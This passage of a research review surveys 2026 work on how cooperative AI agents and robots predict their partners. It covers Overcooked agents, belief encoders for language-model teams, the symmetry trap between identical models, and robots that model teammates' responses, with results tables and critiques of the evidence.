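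- CECP also had the highest average return with human proxies, which are networks trained to imitate recordings of people.
- Seventy-three people each played one short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. CECP earned significantly higher returns than the other five in both kitchens. People rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

A simpler game shows the benefit of training with varied partners as well as in varied environments. Two agents had to meet at one of two goals and stay there. CEC coped well with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it earned only about half as much reward as CECP.

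These differences don't seem to come from an unusually diverse set of partners. On a measure of how much partners' action choices differ, CECP's population scored 0.299, compared with 0.336 for MEP's and 0.429 for that of another method, CoMeDi. CECP's partners all have experience of many kitchens, so the new agent can practise with competent partners in almost any kitchen.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the next-state prediction loss, cross-play performance dropped clearly. Both versions trained with the same kind of partners and environments, so this is fairly direct evidence that the loss helps with unfamiliar AI partners. The evidence that prediction helps with people is less direct, because the study with people had no version without the loss.

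The embedding seems to encode a partner's skill more than its specific plans. A linear classifier could use it to tell whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and became more accurate as the episode went on. The classifier couldn't do this with a CEC agent, but CEC had neither the prediction loss nor the varied partners, so either could explain the difference. When the researchers applied the classifier to games with people, its estimates loosely matched how experienced the players said they were.

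The agent acted on this information. In one situation, it held an onion while the upper pot contained two onions and the nearer pot contained one. With a well-trained partner, it usually used the nearer pot and relied on the partner to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to go to the upper pot, where its onion would complete a soup. Adapting to a partner's ability in this way is useful even if the agent has no detailed idea of what the partner intends to do next.

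### Predictions written as rules

Predictions about an unfamiliar partner can also be written as readable code. Beiwen Zhang, Yongheng Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, present Co-π-tree, a method in which a language model writes two sets of if–then rules. One set predicts what the partner will do, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. After a trial game, the program records which predictions were wrong, and the language model revises the faulty rules. The program keeps a new version only if it scores at least as well as the best one so far.

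With unseen AI partners in five Overcooked kitchens, Co-π-tree's average reward was 35.4% higher than the mean of eight other methods. It was only about 6% higher than the average reward of the best of them, CausalPlan, which uses a language model to choose actions. Unlike CausalPlan, Co-π-tree's finished rules run without a language model, so the agent can respond quickly, and a developer can see which prediction led to a bad move.

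## Teams of language-model agents and of robots

Co-π-tree uses its language model only before the game begins. When the agents are themselves language models, every action is a piece of text that may contain a message, a search query or a command. An agent could hardly predict its teammate's next text word for word, so it has to predict something simpler.

### A belief encoder for language-model agents

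In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) use reinforcement learning to train pairs of agents that both start from Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. Their method, BCMAAC, extends the actor-critic method MAAC, in which each agent acts on its own text history and a central critic takes both histories as input during training.

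BCMAAC adds a small recurrent network, the belief encoder, which doesn't read the text. At every turn, the program gives it a structured summary of what one agent has seen and been told, such as a map of the cells in view and the share of turns already used. The encoder outputs a context vector cⁱₜ for agent i, which enters both the policy and the critic:

π(aⁱₜ | hⁱₜ, cⁱₜ) and V(c¹ₜ, c²ₜ)

The policy still has the agent's text history hⁱₜ, but the critic relies on the two context vectors alone.

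After each episode, a rule reads the record together with the environment's hidden state and writes two labels for every agent and turn. The task label is a list of yes-or-no facts, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge, or whether the agent that edits files knows the path it needs. The partner label is the type of action the teammate took in that turn, from four classes. In the bridge task, these are placing blocks, scouting, communicating and doing nothing. The auxiliary loss is

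L_aux = λ_task L_task + λ_partner L_partner

L_task is a binary cross-entropy, like the intention loss in TBS, and L_partner is the usual cross-entropy on the teammate's action. Unlike in LIAM, the errors of the policy and the critic also train the encoder, so reward directly shapes the context vector. After training, the agents keep the encoder and drop the prediction heads.

The partner label is much coarser than the action labels in most earlier methods. From it, the ego agent can learn that its teammate is about to communicate, but not what the message will be about.

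The experiments cover six tasks of two to four turns:

- Two tasks take place in Minecraft. In Resource Gathering, one agent can collect wood and the other stone and iron. In Bridge Building, the agents start on opposite sides of a gap and have to find out which pillars are safe.
- In the two web tasks, each agent searches a different source, and they combine their evidence into one answer. The sources are English and Chinese passages in one task, and tables and text in the other.
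- In the two tool tasks, one agent can only inspect a simulated phone or file system, and the other can only change it. The second agent can use certain facts only if it learned them in an earlier turn.

The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs. For the web tasks, it shows how well the answers matched the correct ones.

| Task | One trained agent | MAAC | Partner labels only | Task labels only | Both (BCMAAC) |
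|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Gathering | 70.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Bridge Building | 30.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| English and Chinese sources | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Tables and text | 19.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| File system | 66.9 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

Prompting alone was not enough. Untrained pairs never completed either Minecraft task, whether they worked in parallel or took turns in a fixed order.

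BCMAAC's lead over MAAC averages 13.3 points and exceeds twice its standard error in every task. But MAAC lacks both the labels and the structured summaries, and Chen and colleagues didn't test the encoder without any labels. The summaries could account for part of the lead, because a structured map may be easier to learn from than a long exchange of messages.

Comparing the last two columns better isolates the effect of the partner labels. Adding them to the task labels raised all six scores, by 4.9 points on average, although no single gain is more than twice its standard error. The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the partner labels, because in the Minecraft tasks the partner term includes an extra loss on action preferences. Adding task labels to partner labels raised the scores by 7.8 points on average. Bridge Building was the only task where partner labels alone did better than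 task labels alone, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the need to divide the construction work.

They also argue that the auxiliary labels are especially useful when rewards are sparse. These experiments don't really test that, since the agents also earned rewards for partial progress and, in most tasks, for useful messages. The evaluation sets were small, with three maps for Bridge Building and at most 30 examples for any task. Someone also has to design the summaries and labels for each new task, which makes using a general-purpose language model somewhat less convenient.

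### When identical language models predict each other

A less demanding option is to ask a language model what its teammate will do. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Scene* that this fails when the agents are alike and can't communicate. In their test, DivvyBench, two agents have ten steps to take eight targets, and they choose simultaneously at each step. In the "Competitive" setting, an agent can take a target only if the other agent chooses a different one. In the "Cooperative" setting, both have to choose the same one. The agents share a goal in both settings, despite the names.

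Suppose only a red ball and a blue ball are left in the Competitive setting. Each agent expects its copy to take the red one, so both choose blue and neither gets it. Both then revise their plans in the same way and may collide again. Yuan and colleagues call this the symmetry trap.

They measured how often each agent correctly predicted the other's choice. In the basic theory-of-mind prompt, called Classic ToM, the agent writes down what it believes about the other agent, predicts that agent's choice and then picks the best response.

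| Setting | Correct on the first step | Correct on later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 34.3% | 30.5% |
| Cooperative | 91.7% | 91.5% |

Seeing the other agent's earlier moves did not improve the predictions. ProAgent and HypMinds, which use more elaborate prompting, were also right only about 30% of the time on later Competitive steps.

However, even inaccurate predictions helped in the Competitive setting, where Classic ToM completed 72.7% of episodes, compared with 40.7% for ReAct, a prompt that doesn't ask for predictions. Two agents acting on a wrong prediction can still go to different targets. In the Cooperative setting, the predictions were accurate, but Classic ToM completed 86.7% of episodes and ReAct 96.7%. So the accuracy of a prediction is a poor guide to its usefulness here, and the claim that prediction fails when agents must split up is too strong.

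Yuan and colleagues propose an alternative called Theory of Scene, which prompts an agent to consider whether the work is already divided, and whether each target requires the agents to join forces, split up or take turns. The agent then divides the work among the whole team and takes the part that fits its role label, "Leader" or "Follower". The method involves no training and no prediction of the other agent. Agents using it completed 99.3% of Competitive episodes and all Cooperative ones.

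The label is essential. When both agents had identical descriptions and the model generated text without randomness, success in the Competitive setting fell to 0.7%. Randomness alone isn't a good substitute either. Two agents that choose independently with the same probabilities pick different targets from a set of K with a probability of at most 1 − 1/K. To take all eight targets in four steps, they must do so with 8, 6, 4 and 2 targets left, so the chance is at most

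7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

Prompted prediction also scales badly with group size. In GovSim, where agents harvest a shared resource that grows back, Yuan and colleagues increased the group from 5 agents to 100, which leaves each agent with 99 others to predict.

| Prompting method | Other agents named in a prediction | Decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| HypMinds | 92 | 48% |
| Classic ToM | 26 | 37% |
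| ProAgent | 6 | 7% |

When an agent's answer exceeded the length limit or the program couldn't read it, the agent made a default move instead. ProAgent avoided most of these failures only by ignoring nearly all of its teammates. In DivvyBench teams of two to five, all three methods named every teammate.

In GovSim, each agent keeps what it harvests, so the game is not fully cooperative. The pool also did not grow with the group, which made the task harder for larger groups. Theory of Scene's results also fell as groups grew, but more slowly.

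### Does the objection reach trained predictions?

The scaling problem mostly concerns prompted predictions, because the language model writes about each teammate in turn. A trained decoder can make all its predictions in one pass, and the policy receives an embedding whose length needn't grow with the team. BCMAAC's experiments had only two agents, so they don't show whether such an embedding can hold accurate information about 99 teammates.

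The symmetry problem does affect trained agents if they are exact copies and see the same things. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, tested a game in which two agents earn a reward only by choosing different actions. Trained agents with one shared policy succeeded about half the time, no better than choosing at random. Success rose to 100% when each agent drew a random number and shared it, and the ranking of these numbers determined which teammates each agent attended to. More accurate prediction couldn't have solved this problem, because whenever an agent changes its plan in response to a prediction, its copy does the same.

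Most teams in earlier experiments were not in this position. Agents that train together can settle into different roles, as Matiisen and colleagues' agents did with their landmarks. BCMAAC's agents have their own policies, receive different information and can send messages. Prompted prediction can also improve when the agents differ. When Yuan and colleagues replaced one agent with a capable model from another family, Classic ToM's average success in DivvyBench rose from 71.1% to 83.8%, but a weaker replacement didn't help.

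Training also lets a model learn to predict its partner from what the partner did, whereas a prompted model has to reason about its partner much as it would about itself, as SOM does. In *ToM2Vec*, a language model generates ten vectors before reasoning about its own action. It is trained by supervised learning, without a reward, to match them to vectors taken from its partner's actual reasoning.

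| Agent in Overcooked (all Qwen3-8B) | Average score over three kitchens |
|---|---|
| No training or special prompt | 94.7 |
| Prompted to consider its partner | 96.4 |
| Trained to write its prediction as text | 97.6 |
| *ToM2Vec* | 106.7 |
| Told its partner's actual thoughts | 117.7 |

The agent trained to write its prediction as text gained little, so training on the partner's reasoning is evidently not enough by itself. This is probably because a sentence tends to describe one possibility, while vectors can represent several. However, the trained agent appears to have played with an untrained partner, so these results are not a clean test of the symmetry trap.

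Prompting agents to predict their partner's actions can also hurt performance when the agents are not copies of each other. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 household tasks to a robot and a simulated human with different abilities. They tested four language models, each with four levels of information about the partner and the objects. Asking the agents to predict their partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. The researchers suggest that agents skipped jobs because they expected their partner to do them. Seeing what the partner was doing was more useful, and reduced unnecessary work for all four models.

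An agent can also predict its partner's intention correctly but fail to act on the prediction. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) describe agents that know their partner has switched to another job but carry on with a plan that no longer fits. Their own agent uses Bayes' rule to track the partner's current job, and interrupts its plan when the partner's actions contradict the estimate.

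### Predicting how the team will respond to an action

A teammate's next move can depend on what the ego agent does now. Suppose two robots are carrying an object, and one is about to turn while its partner is still adjusting its grip. The partner can finish if the first robot waits, but may lose hold of the object if the first robot turns. A prediction that the partner will probably finish is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the first robot waits or turns.

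Ordinary action prediction estimates P(aʲₜ₊₁ | hₜ), which averages over the ego agent's usual actions. A conditional prediction estimates P(aʲₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) for each action aₜ the ego agent might take. The two predictions differ only from the next step onwards, because all agents act at once. World models and CECP's next-state decoder also take the ego agent's action as an input, but they predict what will happen without separating the action's direct effect from the effect of the teammates' response.

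In *Before We Act*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train robots to make this distinction. In their method, CARE, a robot starts with the action from its normal policy and considers five variants: waiting briefly, pulling back, moving its gripper earlier or later, and moving more slowly.

To produce labels, a simulator runs every option twice from the same moment. In the "reactive" run, the teammates respond to what the robot does. In the "replay" run, they repeat the commands they would have given if the robot had taken its normal action. The program scores each run with a team utility U, which rewards progress and completion and subtracts costs for conflicts, duplicated work and delay. For variant k,

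A(k) = U_reactive(k) − U_reactive(normal)

D(k) = U_replay(k) − U_replay(normal)

R(k) = A(k) − D(k)

D is the direct advantage of the variant if the teammates carry on as planned, A is its total advantage, and R is the part that comes from their response. For example, suppose waiting loses the team 2 points if the partner repeats its planned commands, but gains 3 if the partner uses the time to improve its grip. Then D = −2, A = 3 and R = 5. A robot that expected its partner to repeat its planned commands would wrongly decide not to wait.

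In 108 of 180 test decisions, the teammates' response changed which option was best. The table shows how much of the possible improvement over the normal action each version achieved in those cases.

| What the network learned to predict | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| D only | 6% |
| A only | 39% |
| A and the four utilities that determine D and R | 45% |
| A, D and R (CARE) | 56% |

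The robot chooses between variants using a cautious estimate of A, not R. R is therefore an auxiliary target, meant to improve the features that also predict A. The third row shows that this helps even when the network already has the same information in another form.

The effect on completed tasks is less certain. In six simulated tasks from RoboFactory, a set of exercises for robot arms, CARE succeeded in 85.8% of trials and the best other method in 72.5%. But CARE's normal policy achieved 80.8% without the variants, so choosing between variants added only about six successes in 120 trials. With physical robots, CARE completed 37 of 40 trials, compared with 33 without the variants and 23 for the best other policy.

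CARE first trains its normal policy to imitate demonstrations, with auxiliary losses on future images and on teammates' positions and actions. It then trains the response model on the simulated outcomes by supervised learning. It does not use reinforcement learning. The team utility resembles a reward, but CARE uses it only to produce labels and to train the choice between fixed variants.

Demonstrations alone couldn't provide these labels, because they show the response only to the action the robot took. CARE therefore needs a simulator that can return to the same moment, including the same random numbers. The labels also assume teammates follow their normal policies, but in use every robot can switch to a variant. CARE replaced about 6% of normal actions in the RoboFactory tests, so the mismatch may be small, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how often several robots switched at once.

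### Box-pushing robots that predict the next images

*Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues, 2026) also uses only imitation learning. Teams of up to 40 small robots push boxes into a hole in the middle of a room. Each robot relies on its own camera and can't communicate. A person steers one robot with a joystick, and the policy learns to reproduce the person's commands from the camera images.

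The policy turns each image into an embedding zₜ. An extra recurrent network predicts the next two embeddings, and the total loss is

L = L_imitation + 0.005 L_routing + 0.0005 L_future

L_imitation is the error in the robot's speed commands. L_routing affects how the policy divides its work between two smaller networks, and L_future is the squared error in the predicted embeddings. The robots process five images per second, so the prediction reaches only 0.4 seconds ahead. It also covers the whole image, and much of the change in the image comes from the robot's own movement. Training on L_future is therefore closer to ordinary next-observation prediction than to predicting another robot's intention.

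Matsumoto and colleagues collected two main kinds of data with other robots in view. In the first, the other robots stood still, and in the second, they moved under a previously trained policy. The future-embedding loss improved performance when the training data included moving robots, but reduced it when the other robots had only stood still. This makes sense, because a policy can't learn how other robots move from demonstrations where they stay still.

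Even so, the best policy was trained without the loss, on data with stationary robots. With ten robots, it moved significantly more boxes than the policy trained among moving robots (p = 0.027), whose robots often got stuck in traffic jams. Matsumoto and colleagues suspect that demonstrations among moving robots are less consistent. The prediction loss made up for part of this disadvantage, but tripling the amount of data generally helped more. Each result is an average of only three runs.

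All the retested policies also did much better when the person had steered using only the robot's camera. When the person could see the whole room, some commands probably depended on things outside the robot's view, so the policy could not learn those commands from its images.
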